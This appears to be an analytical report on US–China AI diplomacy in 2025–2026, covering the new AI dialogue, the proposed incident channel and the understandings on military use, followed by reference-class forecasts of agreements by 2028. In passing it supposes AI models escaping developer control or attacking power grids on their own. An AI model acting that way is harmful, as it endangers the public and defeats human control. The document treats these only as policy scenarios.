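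Neither government has given a full public explanation, but several causes are fairly plain. The new administration had inherited a promise to meet at an unspecified time, which was easy to ignore. Trade disputes then dominated the relationship. In April the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent and China responded with tariffs of 125 per cent, and in October China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need. Trump and Xi did not meet until 30 October, in Busan, South Korea. They named AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to Fudan University, but set no date for talks.

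The administration also opposed international rules on AI. On 6 November the United States and Russia voted in a UN committee against two resolutions on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). One, broader than the Lima statement, called for human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The General Assembly passed it in December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN record lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine opponents, but not China.

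The United States was objecting to the forum. Explaining its vote on the other resolution, it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Its no vote therefore does not show that it had abandoned the Lima statement. Britain and France also voted no, although they had made the 2022 promise. Since China wants the UN to be the main channel, a forecaster should be more doubtful about a global agreement that includes both countries than about a bilateral one.

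Neither government renounced or extended the Lima statement in 2025. The closest thing to an extension is the understanding on human involvement in major military operations that Bessent described in November 2026.

Long gaps after a change of president also occurred in the Cold War. Reagan took office in January 1981, and his administration opened the INF talks ten months later and START after 17 months. The gap under Trump, who had been back in office for 11 months at the end of 2025, is therefore weak evidence that his administration was unusually hostile to talks, and better evidence that a new president delays negotiations by about a year. The next inauguration is due in January 2029, so a forecast for a question that closes in 2030 should allow for another such delay.

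## Dating the AI agreements of 2026

The US and China resumed official contact on AI in 2026 through three meetings between Trump and Xi, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The meetings produced a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and several looser understandings. Most of these have only been announced so far, so a forecaster needs separate dates for when each was announced, signed and put into practice.

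### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, according to the aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The announcement gave no agenda. Bessent said the talks could start in four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

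They started after about 18. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The session was probably on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. That Sunday, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The proposal left out chip controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

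Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. That morning Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. But at the summit Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Trump's account of China's position was incomplete at best, which is a good reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has described.

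The governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel as Xi's visit ended, less than a week after Bessent proposed the channel. It may have been agreed quickly because the idea was already respectable in Beijing. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrower steps, including technical exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had also supported incident reporting, provided it was reciprocal and Washington did not write the rules alone. Neither speaks for the government, but the September announcement contained little that they had not already recommended.

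The wait for the dialogue was four months counted from the May agreement, or five counted from April, when a US Treasury official put AI on the summit agenda. The median wait in the US–Soviet cases was about 24 months. The wait was 28 months if a forecaster instead treats the session as the delayed second round of the 2024 Geneva talks. Four or five months seems fairer because a new administration had negotiated a new dialogue, but this case does not show that China and the United States always arrange talks this quickly.

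### Two texts and two names

The White House issued its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a much shorter account, *Urgent* (2026), the next day. The American wording in the table comes from Berkowitz.

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI" | "Artificial intelligence (AI)" |
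| Purpose of the dialogue | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The two accounts match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua did not use the term. In November, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, used "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. Beijing seems willing to repeat the American term without adopting it.

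The label could affect what the channel covers. Superintelligence (SI) ordinarily means AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI in general. If officials read "SI incidents" in the ordinary sense, the channel might cover almost nothing that exists today, while in Trump's sense a faked video or a driverless car crash could qualify. A forecasting question should therefore identify the dialogue and channel by their date and parties, and accept either label. Otherwise, someone may count the "SI Dialogue" and the "AI Dialogue" as two agreements.

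Translation creates another difficulty. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against the "safety risks" of AI, according to one official English version, or its "security risks", according to another. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. American officials usually use "safety" to refer to accidents and loss of control, and "security" to refer to attacks or hostile states, so the two governments could agree to discuss *anquan* but have different risks in mind.

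### Whether the November round met

It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. In a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent spoke of the dialogue's work as still to come. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later EconoTimes also described the talks as due. On 24 November, six days before the end of the month, Caixin still gave November as the date.

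A lack of news would be only weak evidence that the late November session did not happen. The September session became public a few days later, when the commerce ministry mentioned it in a trade briefing. Officials could have held the November session just as quietly, perhaps by video, which is how the two countries' new Board of Trade met on 13 November.

For now, a forecaster should record one session of the dialogue, in September, and leave the second as unconfirmed. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen should not count as the November round, although Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met for an hour and also discussed farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, whereas a session of the dialogue needs delegations with AI as their subject.

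Holding a second session matters more than holding it on time, because the 2024 Geneva dialogue never had one. If the session slipped into December or January, the delay would be shorter than the one between May and September. A six-month delay would look much more like what happened in 2024.

### The incident channel and the Hotline

Berkowitz reported that some people have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 Hotline was actually a teleprinter link. Its negotiators settled the practical details before signing, in an annex that set out the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a back-up radio circuit through Tangier, and the equipment each side would supply. Each government also agreed to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

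In 2026 the two sides reversed this order, announcing the channel first and leaving the details for later. In his November speech, Bessent said only that they had agreed to establish the channel. Its staffing and procedures were still not public, so the time it took to reach the September announcement can't be compared directly with the six months the Hotline took from working paper to signature.

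The date when each line starts working is a fairer comparison. The Hotline carried its first message on 30 August 1963, 71 days after the signing and less than nine months after the United States proposed it as a separate measure. The incident channel would match the Hotline's time from signing to first message if it opened by 6 December 2026, but nothing public by mid-November suggested that it would. It would match the time from proposal to first message if it opened by early June 2027, which looks much more achievable.

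Deciding who answers and what counts as an incident is more likely to delay an AI channel than the technology, since two governments can exchange telephone numbers and encrypted messages in an afternoon. The Hotline needed no list of incidents, because a president or premier could use it whenever a crisis seemed serious enough. Officials running an AI channel can't rely on a leader's judgement every time a model behaves strangely.

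The American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent later spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. Suppose that criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down an American port. Under Bessent's later description, China should send the warning, but its government may know nothing about the attack until the Americans report it. Under the earlier description, the United States should report the attack on itself.

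In this respect the 1971 accidents agreement is a closer match than the Hotline. Its wording about unexplained incidents that could lead to war gave officials at least a rough threshold, though the agreement took up to 22 months. A similar threshold for AI might exclude most commercial failures but include a model that attacks another country's power grid on its own. Xiao argues for such a channel because one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, so a threshold based on that danger would have some Chinese support.

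A government may also hesitate to use the channel once it exists. If it warns a rival that a model has escaped its developer's control, it reveals a weakness, and perhaps a capability the developer had kept secret. Washington and Moscow had less of this problem with the Hotline because they mostly used it to explain their intentions. When war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967, they used it to assure each other that they did not mean to join in.

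It would be reasonable to call a channel "working" once both governments have named the offices responsible and exchanged at least one message, even a trial one. Hotline operators sent test messages every hour. A joint exercise with an invented incident, which Xiao also recommended, would be better evidence than another announcement because it would show whether officials on both sides agreed about when to send an alert.

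### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the same day as their three-way summit with Putin. The first official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control. It also said the two had agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control the phrase concerns nuclear forces, but here it also covers trade, drugs and online fraud. A forecaster who saw only the phrase might wrongly conclude that the two countries had opened nuclear talks.

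Trump had told the other Asia-Pacific leaders earlier that day that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for cooperation on AI safety. But Trump also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He then told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, though they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

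These remarks can be reconciled. Trump objects to rules that other governments would apply to American companies. The dialogue and the incident channel impose no such rules, but a cap on training compute would. The two measures may therefore be close to the most that this administration wants, rather than first steps towards a limit. But Bessent said in New York that the two countries would have to manage new areas of risk as the technology advances, so the administration has not ruled out going further.

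The most substantial claim came the next day, when Bessent described the understanding that a human must be involved before any major military operation begins. It is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional forces, but it may also be weaker. The Lima statement calls for human *control* of a decision, while a human can be *involved* in an operation by approving a plan written by software. The understanding as Bessent described it would allow drones to choose their own targets once a general has authorised an attack. Hardly any government would let a machine start a war by itself, so neither side seems to have given up much.

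Beijing has not clearly confirmed the understanding about military operations. Neither Chinese account of the meeting mentions them, and Xi's general call for human control is compatible with the understanding but falls short of it. No joint text is public, whereas in Lima both governments published nearly the same sentence within hours. Until a Chinese official repeats the point about military operations, it is an American official's account of a private conversation and doesn't qualify as a statement of principle.

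The omission could have an innocent explanation. China's main account of the Lima meeting also left out the sentence on military AI, although Beijing endorsed it elsewhere. Beijing may have thought a general sentence was enough this time, or preferred to keep a military subject out of a friendly summary. Bessent may also have turned a remark the presidents agreed on into something firmer. A forecaster can't tell from the omission alone which of these happened.

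Chinese experts had suggested extending the Lima statement in other ways. In May Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposed that more nuclear powers join it and that China and the United States add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Such a text would require more than Bessent's understanding, because the two militaries would have to discuss how they use AI now.

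### The memorandum on military crisis communications

In Washington the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The work is meant to lead to a memorandum that would add to the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries and the existing rules for ships and aircraft.

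The effort to set up military channels predates the AI talks. In early November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed to create channels for calming disputes. Nearly 11 months later their governments were promising to work faster, which suggests that progress had been slow. If a memorandum follows, its negotiating time should be counted from November 2025 rather than from the Washington summit.

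The memorandum should count as an AI agreement only if its text covers AI, but it could be useful in an AI crisis either way. If an autonomous drone fired on a ship in the South China Sea, the two militaries would want to speak immediately, and a line run by civilian officials might be the wrong one to use. But it may be unclear for hours whether an AI-assisted cyberattack on a military network is a military matter, so the governments will need to decide which channel takes precedence.

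### Why finance and trade officials lead the talks

In 2024 diplomats and White House security staff ran the AI dialogue. In 2026 it grew out of trade consultations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The most likely reason for the change is convenience, since the trade negotiators had met eight times by September and had direct access to their presidents, while the diplomats' AI dialogue had stopped after one session. Bessent also had his own reason to take an interest, since he had spent the spring warning American banks about attacks by new AI models.

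This arrangement probably helps explain why an incident channel could go from proposal to announcement in less than a week. The officials were already in the same room, the summit was days away, and each side wanted results for its president to announce. CBS News reported that, according to analysts, the summit produced no major breakthroughs but set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

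It also makes AI talks dependent on trade. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi want to maintain it, but a return to the 2025 tariffs could easily stop the AI sessions, even if nothing had gone wrong in them. China might also use the trade setting to ask for relief from chip controls, although the September proposal on incidents left them out.

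Trade officials also may not be the right people to finish the work. The Incidents at Sea agreement was quick partly because naval officers negotiated it. For an AI channel, the equivalent would be people who test models and respond to cyberattacks. Their presence in the delegations would be a better sign of progress than the rank of the delegation leaders. The defence ministries would have to take part in the understanding on military operations, and Bessent does not represent the Pentagon.

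### Counting each agreement once

The outcomes of 2026 fit into a short table. None of them has a signed text that either government has made public.

| Outcome | First announced | Evidence that it works | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Mid-May, by China's foreign ministry | One session in September; November session unconfirmed | 4 months from announcement to first session |
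| Incident channel | 25–26 September, by both governments | None by mid-November | Under a week from proposal to announcement; more than 2 months since |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Faster work promised in September | None | About 13 months since the 2025 agreement to set up channels |
| Human involvement in major military operations | 20 November, by Bessent | Nothing to put into operation | Start date unknown |
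| Minimum guardrails | 19 November, by Trump | No definition | Start date unknown |

News coverage makes this list look longer than it is. The dialogue alone appeared as new at least three times: in May, when the presidents agreed to establish it; in September, when the commerce ministry said it had held its first session; and two days later, when the governments agreed to establish it again. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the White House meeting of 24 September with launching the dialogue, though the first session had already taken place. After Shenzhen, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported a wish to cooperate on safety rules, which may be the same remark as the one about minimum guardrails.

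A forecaster who counts announcements will overestimate how fast agreements are arriving. From mid-May to the end of November was about 6.5 months. Three announcements of the dialogue, plus the incident channel, the military understanding, the guardrails and the wish to cooperate, make seven. If agreements arrived at random at a steady rate of *r* a month, the chance of at least one more within a month would be

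1 − e^(−*r*)

With seven agreements, *r* is about 1.08 and the chance is 66 per cent. But both governments have confirmed only two separate AI outcomes, the dialogue and the channel, and with two, *r* is about 0.31 and the chance is 26 per cent. The difference comes entirely from counting the same things more than once. Neither figure is a good forecast, because the announcements clustered around summits instead of arriving at random.

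The September session is a start date, like the opening of SALT in 1969, for any incident procedures or testing practices that the dialogue produces. It does not mark the start of negotiations on a verified limit, because neither government has put a limit on the agenda.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thinks both sides may prefer to show results on farm trade first because it is easier than AI or chips. If the two governments announce in Miami that the incident channel has opened, a forecaster should record this as a new stage of the September agreement. A published list of incidents that each side must report would be a new commitment, as would Chinese confirmation of the understanding on military operations.

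## Turning the evidence into a forecast

The US–Soviet durations come from a different pair of governments, and the US–China AI talks of 2026 are too recent to show how the two countries conclude negotiations. The United States and China have made other agreements on security and trade since the 1990s. These form a second reference class, though most of them cover subjects unlike AI.

### Four earlier US–China agreements

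In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air above it. It took effect at once, and either side can end it with three months' notice, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1998). Clinton and Jiang had announced it in principle the previous October, so the last stage took under three months. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014) records that Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, judged the agreement a success in July 2000. But it had set no rules for how pilots should behave, and in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island.

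The meetings also stopped whenever relations soured. China broke off military contacts after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The Pentagon announced plans to resume the maritime talks the following January, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. China cut contacts again when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The two countries' top officers held a call 16 months later, in December 2023, Task & Purpose reported. The Congressional Research Service says China's military has repeatedly suspended contacts and then used the timing of their return as leverage.

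In June 2013 Xi proposed to Obama that their armed forces notify each other of major activities and agree on rules for encounters. The governments announced two memoranda on these subjects in November 2014, 17 months later, and extended the rules to encounters between aircraft in 2015. They also added a voluntary procedure for warning each other of a military crisis, according to the text held by the USC U.S.-China Institute. Compliance has been uneven. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky approaches to American ones in two years, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November.

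In the quickest of the four agreements, the US and Chinese governments promised in September 2015 not to carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The US government was openly considering sanctions at the time, and Xi was about to make a state visit. He sent a senior security official to Washington on 9 September, and the two presidents announced the promise on the 25th. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the next year, though the decline had started in 2014. By late 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

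The Phase One trade deal took longest. Negotiators held their first formal round in May 2018, and the two governments signed on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. It bought less than 60 per cent of the promised total. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, and China did better on its promises to open its financial markets.

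| Agreement | Clock starts | Signed or announced | Months | How well the parties kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultation agreement | October 1997, announcement in principle | January 1998 | 3 | Meetings lapsed in 1999 and 2022, then resumed |
| Memoranda on notification and encounters | June 2013, Xi's proposal | November 2014 | 17 | In part, with many risky intercepts |
| Promise on commercial cyber theft | 9 September 2015, talks in Washington | 25 September 2015 | Under 1 | Apparently for a year or two |
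| Phase One trade deal | May 2018, first formal round | January 2020 | 20 | Purchases below 60 per cent of the target |

The median for the four agreements is 10 months, or 12 if the Lima statement, which took 12 months, is included. The choice of start date matters as much here as it did for the test ban. Counting from when each subject first became a serious issue raises the median for the four to about 28 months. The count then starts in 1994 for the maritime agreement, when an American carrier encountered a Chinese submarine, in 2013 for the cyber promise, when Obama complained to Xi, and in 2017 for Phase One, when the US began its trade investigation.

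At least two comparable efforts failed. Talks on an investment treaty opened in 2008 but had produced nothing to sign when Obama left office in 2017, and the arms control consultations of November 2023 ended after one meeting. If the Lima statement counts as a fifth success, five of the seven efforts succeeded, a rate of about 0.7. The US–Soviet limits had the same success rate by coincidence. Both counts probably miss unannounced talks.

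Washington and Beijing can therefore agree quickly when a summit is near and the text requires little verification. None of the four agreements limited weapons or let inspectors into a military site, so they are much better evidence of how long it takes to negotiate communication channels and joint statements than of how long a verified limit would take.

### Three questions for the end of 2028

A forecast needs a question that two people who dislike each other would resolve the same way. These three all close on 31 December 2028:

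1. Will the AI incident channel be working? Both governments must have named the office that answers it, and they must have exchanged at least one message that either has made public. A test message counts.
2. Will the two governments have signed a non-binding text on testing AI models or on military uses of AI? It must be one document with signatures from both sides and at least one specific undertaking. Two separate accounts of the same meeting don't count.
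3. Will they have signed a verified limit on AI development? It must be a binding cap or ban on training, computing power or a class of models, with agreed means of checking. A treaty with other countries counts if both sign it. A framework that leaves the number for later does not.

The first question is about a working channel because both governments promised in September to set one up, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. A question about agreeing to a channel would have resolved then, before anyone could send a message through it.

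The existing defence hotline is another reason for care. Fortune (2023) reports that one capital asks the other for a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. American calls have gone unanswered. An AI model attacking a power grid could finish well within 48 hours, so a forecaster who cares whether a hotline is useful might require a reply to a test message within an hour. Adding that requirement should make the forecast probability much lower.

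### The constant-rate formula

The simplest way to turn a median duration into a probability is to assume that talks have the same chance of finishing in every month. Half of them are then unfinished after the median of *m* months, a quarter after 2*m*, and so on. The chance that talks finish within the *t* months left before a question closes is

P = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

For the six treaties on missiles and warheads from SALT I to New START, leaving out START II, *m* is 51 months. The years 2027 and 2028 give *t* = 24, so

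P = 1 − 2^(−24/51) ≈ 0.28

or 28 per cent, if talks are already open and eventually succeed.

The formula gives talks that have dragged on for four years the same chance of finishing next month as talks that opened yesterday. A forecaster can therefore use it without knowing how far the negotiators have got, which makes it convenient but also flawed.

The six treaties took roughly 6, 11, 30, 72, 79 and 109 months, with the Moscow Treaty's 6 months counted from Bush and Putin's summit in November 2001. The durations form two groups with nothing between 30 and 72 months, where the formula would put 29 per cent of cases. The median of 51 months falls in that gap. Removing one slow treaty lowers the median to 30 and raises the 24-month forecast to 43 per cent, while removing one quick treaty raises the median to 72 and lowers the forecast to 21 per cent.

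The averages don't fit a constant rate either. A constant rate would make the mean duration about 1.44 times the median, because a few talks would run for a very long time, but here both are 51 months. Fitting the rate to the mean instead would give a median of about 35 months and a forecast of 37 per cent.

Six cases are too few to rule out a constant rate statistically, but there is good reason to doubt it. The two quick treaties took some or all of their verification from START I. The other four had to settle new issues, and none was ready within 24 months. Negotiators who have to invent inspections can't sign in the second month, so the constant-rate formula overstates the chance of an early signature for a first agreement on a new subject. A forecaster should treat its short-term results as upper limits.

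### A working incident channel

The main uncertainty here is how long the details will take. This stage went quickly in two earlier cases. The US–Soviet Hotline carried a message 71 days after the agreement was signed. The US and Chinese foreign ministers signed an agreement on a line between their leaders in April 1998, and the line opened during Clinton's visit that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

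The US and China took years to agree on a defence hotline, but installing it looked likely to be quick. US officials proposed the hotline in the early 2000s and reached agreement only in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks, a website on security policy. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reported at the time that the Pentagon expected it to be operating within the month, though a Chinese spokesperson would not commit to a date.

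Unlike these lines, the AI channel is still only an agreement in principle. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1999 study that found China's military preferred to agree on broad principles before specific activities, while the Pentagon started with specific activities. If that is still true, Beijing may see the announcement as the main part of the agreement and be in no hurry to settle the rest.

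A forecaster can allow for this by treating the details as a fresh negotiation over a channel, with the 14 to 17 months estimated earlier. Taking the middle of that range, 15.5 months:

1 − 2^(−24/15.5) ≈ 0.66

Two assumptions reduce this figure. The first is that the talks have a 90 per cent chance of surviving long enough to finish, since the agreement in principle already exists. The second is that, if a message succeeds, there is a 90 per cent chance that either government makes it public. The forecast is 0.66 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 53 per cent.

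That estimate is probably a little low. Both US–Soviet channels took less than 24 months, whereas the formula implies that only two-thirds would. Replacing 0.66 with 0.85 (another assumption) gives 69 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is about halfway between the two estimates. After the same two deductions, the formula gives 76 per cent if the median is the Hotline's six months, and 43 per cent if it is the accidents agreement's 22 months.

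China's reluctance to negotiate should not reduce this estimate any further, because it mostly affects whether talks open, and these talks have already opened. The 15.5 months already include the extra time for cases where companies notice an incident before their governments do.

### A signed text on testing or military use

Officials have two possible subjects for an agreement. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the governments plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, and Bessent has described an understanding on human involvement in military operations. But experts can compare tests for years without signing anything, and the presidents may be content with an unwritten understanding.

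The 2014 memoranda are the closest precedent because they were signed, voluntary and new to both militaries. They took 17 months. Assume a 60 per cent chance that officials start drafting a text on either subject by the middle of 2027, which would leave 18 months. With the 0.7 success rate from the US–China cases, the forecast is

0.6 × 0.7 × (1 − 2^(−18/17)) ≈ 0.22

or about 20 per cent. Using the 10-month median for all four agreements would give 30 per cent, and the 28-month median would give 15.

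The requirement for signatures does a lot of work here. The Lima statement would not have qualified, and neither would the 2015 promise on cyber theft. If matching statements by the two governments were enough, six to 12 months would be the better guide, as it was for the Lima wording. Taking nine months as the median, and assuming a 75 per cent chance that officials start work on such a statement by mid-2027, the forecast rises to

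0.75 × 0.7 × (1 − 2^(−18/9)) ≈ 0.39

Counting joint statements as agreements can make a forecasting question resolve sooner. Good Judgment Open (2025), a public forecasting site, asked when the United States and China would next reach a trade agreement, and counted a joint statement as well as a signed deal. The question resolved in its earliest window, by 11 June 2025. The crowd's final forecast gave that window only a 51 per cent chance. The Phase One trade deal, which needed a signed text, had taken 20 months.

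*US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*, a question on Manifold, where traders bet play money on outcomes, is stricter about content. Near-identical statements within 24 hours of each other would count, but only if they named a specific set of tests or a method that both countries will use. Recognising each other's separate tests would not be enough. This is a sensible standard for judging whether cooperation on testing has technical substance, and it would exclude nearly everything that diplomats usually call a framework.

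### A verified limit on AI development

Neither government has put a limit on the agenda, so the 28 per cent doesn't apply. The forecaster has to multiply by the chance that talks open, and use only the months left after they do. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they open by the end of 2027, with 12 months left, the result is

0.3 × (1 − 2^(−12/51)) ≈ 0.045

or about 5 per cent. Talks that open earlier would have longer to run and talks that open during 2028 would have less, but neither changes the answer much.

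The remaining adjustments lower it further.

| Step | Input | Where the input comes from | Forecast after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks are already open | *m* = 51, *t* = 24 | Median counted, open talks supposed for illustration | 28% |
| Talks open by the end of 2027 | 30% chance, *t* = 12 | Assumed | 4.5% |
| The limit needs inspectors | *m* = 72 | Counted | 3.3% |
| The sides are unequal and the checking devices unfinished | *m* = 102 | 18 and 12 months added by judgement | 2.3% |
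| Some talks fail | Multiply by 0.7 | Counted from ten US–Soviet attempts and later US–Russian ones | 1.6% |

A calculation like this can easily count the same cause twice. China's refusal to lock in a gap, its distrust of disclosure and Washington's preference for chip controls all affect whether talks open, so they should be counted only in the 30 per cent. The 72 months already include years of argument over inspectors, so only the unfinished checking devices add time. The failed talks behind the 0.7 include some that collapsed because of crises elsewhere, so a separate deduction for tariffs or Taiwan would count that risk twice.

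Two differences between the cases require no adjustment to the forecast. The first is the rapid progress of AI, which could hurry governments or make their drafts obsolete, and the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. The second is the need to bind private companies, but the laws to do so would mostly come after signature, when the question has already resolved. The next US inauguration also comes three weeks too late to affect the forecast.

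The 30 per cent chance that talks open by the end of 2027 is too high. It is roughly the earlier estimate for a first session within two years of a serious proposal, when the American government prefers its export controls, and nobody has made such a proposal yet. At a constant rate, 30 per cent over two years is about 16 per cent over the first year. If there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the governments makes the proposal early in 2027, the chance of talks by the end of that year is nearer 8 per cent. That lowers the final forecast from 1.6 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

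Other choices raise the forecast. The table below leaves out the 0.7 for failed talks so that the effect of the reference class is easier to see.

| Reference class and start date | Median in months | Talks open now, 24 months left | 30% chance of opening, 12 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US–China agreements, from their last stage of talks | 10 | 81% | 17% |
| New START alone | 11 | 78% | 16% |
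| Strategic treaties including START II | 30 | 43% | 7% |
| Six strategic treaties | 51 | 28% | 5% |
| Verified limits with inspection | 72 | 21% | 3% |
| The same, adjusted for AI | 102 | 15% | 2% |

The INF Treaty and START I took a median of about 104 months from proposal to signature. If a US–China AI agreement were proposed today, that median would give it a 15 per cent chance of being signed within 24 months. A forecast that counts from the proposal should not include a separate probability that talks will open, because the 104 months already include the wait for talks to begin.

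The top two rows are poor comparisons because New START renewed an existing system and the US–China agreements limited no weapons. The US–China agreements still deserve a little weight, since the same two governments have surprised observers before. With 10 per cent of the weight on those agreements and 90 per cent on the adjusted figure for inspected limits, the chance of finishing within 12 months is 0.1 × 56 + 0.9 × 8, or about 13 per cent. Multiplying this by the 30 per cent and the 0.7 gives 2.7 per cent. Equal weights would give 6.8 per cent.

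A forecast of 2 per cent seems fair for the verified limit. This is higher than the strict calculation supports, to leave some room for an agreement with no real precedent, such as paired national pauses that each side lets the other check. A forecaster could defend anything from 0.5 to 5 per cent. A forecast of 20 per cent would be justified only if talks were already open, or if there were a strong reason to think that an AI treaty would be as quick as New START.

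### Published forecasts

Forecasters on Metaculus, which combines volunteers' predictions, are more hopeful. They put the chance that the United States and China agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development at 9 per cent, according to a June 2026 copy of a list on the site.

Older Metaculus questions concern a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* put the chance that both countries would sign one before 2030 at 35 per cent. By August 2025 the figure had fallen to 26 per cent. A similar question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), stood at 19 per cent in July 2025. This forecast is probably lower because countries can sign a treaty and never join it, as with the nuclear test ban. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's thin market *Will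 there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a halt with serious enforcement by the end of 2033 at 23 per cent.

These questions close at different times. If a crowd gives probability *P* over *T* months, a constant rate implies this for any 24 of them:

1 − (1 − *P*)^(24/*T*)

| Forecast | Date of copy | Published probability | Implied for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
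| Agreement to limit frontier development before 2029 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 9% | 7% |
| Both sign an AI treaty before 2030 (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 35% | 16% |
| The same question (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 26% | 13% |
| Both party to an AI treaty before 2030 (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 19% | 9% |
| International moratorium by the end of 2033 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 23% | 6% |

The gap between 7 per cent and 2 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the Metaculus forecasters' 7 per cent may include agreements that are not verified limits. An "agreement to limit" AI could be a political promise with no inspectors, and a treaty that only "monitors" development might limit nothing. If a quarter of the agreements they have in mind would count as verified limits, their forecast for those is just under 2 per cent. But they may also know something that a list of old treaties leaves out,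 so a forecaster who trusts crowds could reasonably move from 2 to 3 per cent.

All of these forecasts predate the September summit. They should probably be higher now, because the dialogue exists and has met, but only a little, because its agenda has no limit.

In May, the prediction market for a shared testing benchmark by the end of 2027 stood at 25 per cent. Almost no money had been bet on it, and the automated forecaster that wrote the question put the chance at 7 per cent in its explanation. The lower figure seems the better estimate for a demanding text with a near deadline. It is also consistent with a 20 per cent chance of a signed text that has an extra year and can be vaguer or concern military use instead.

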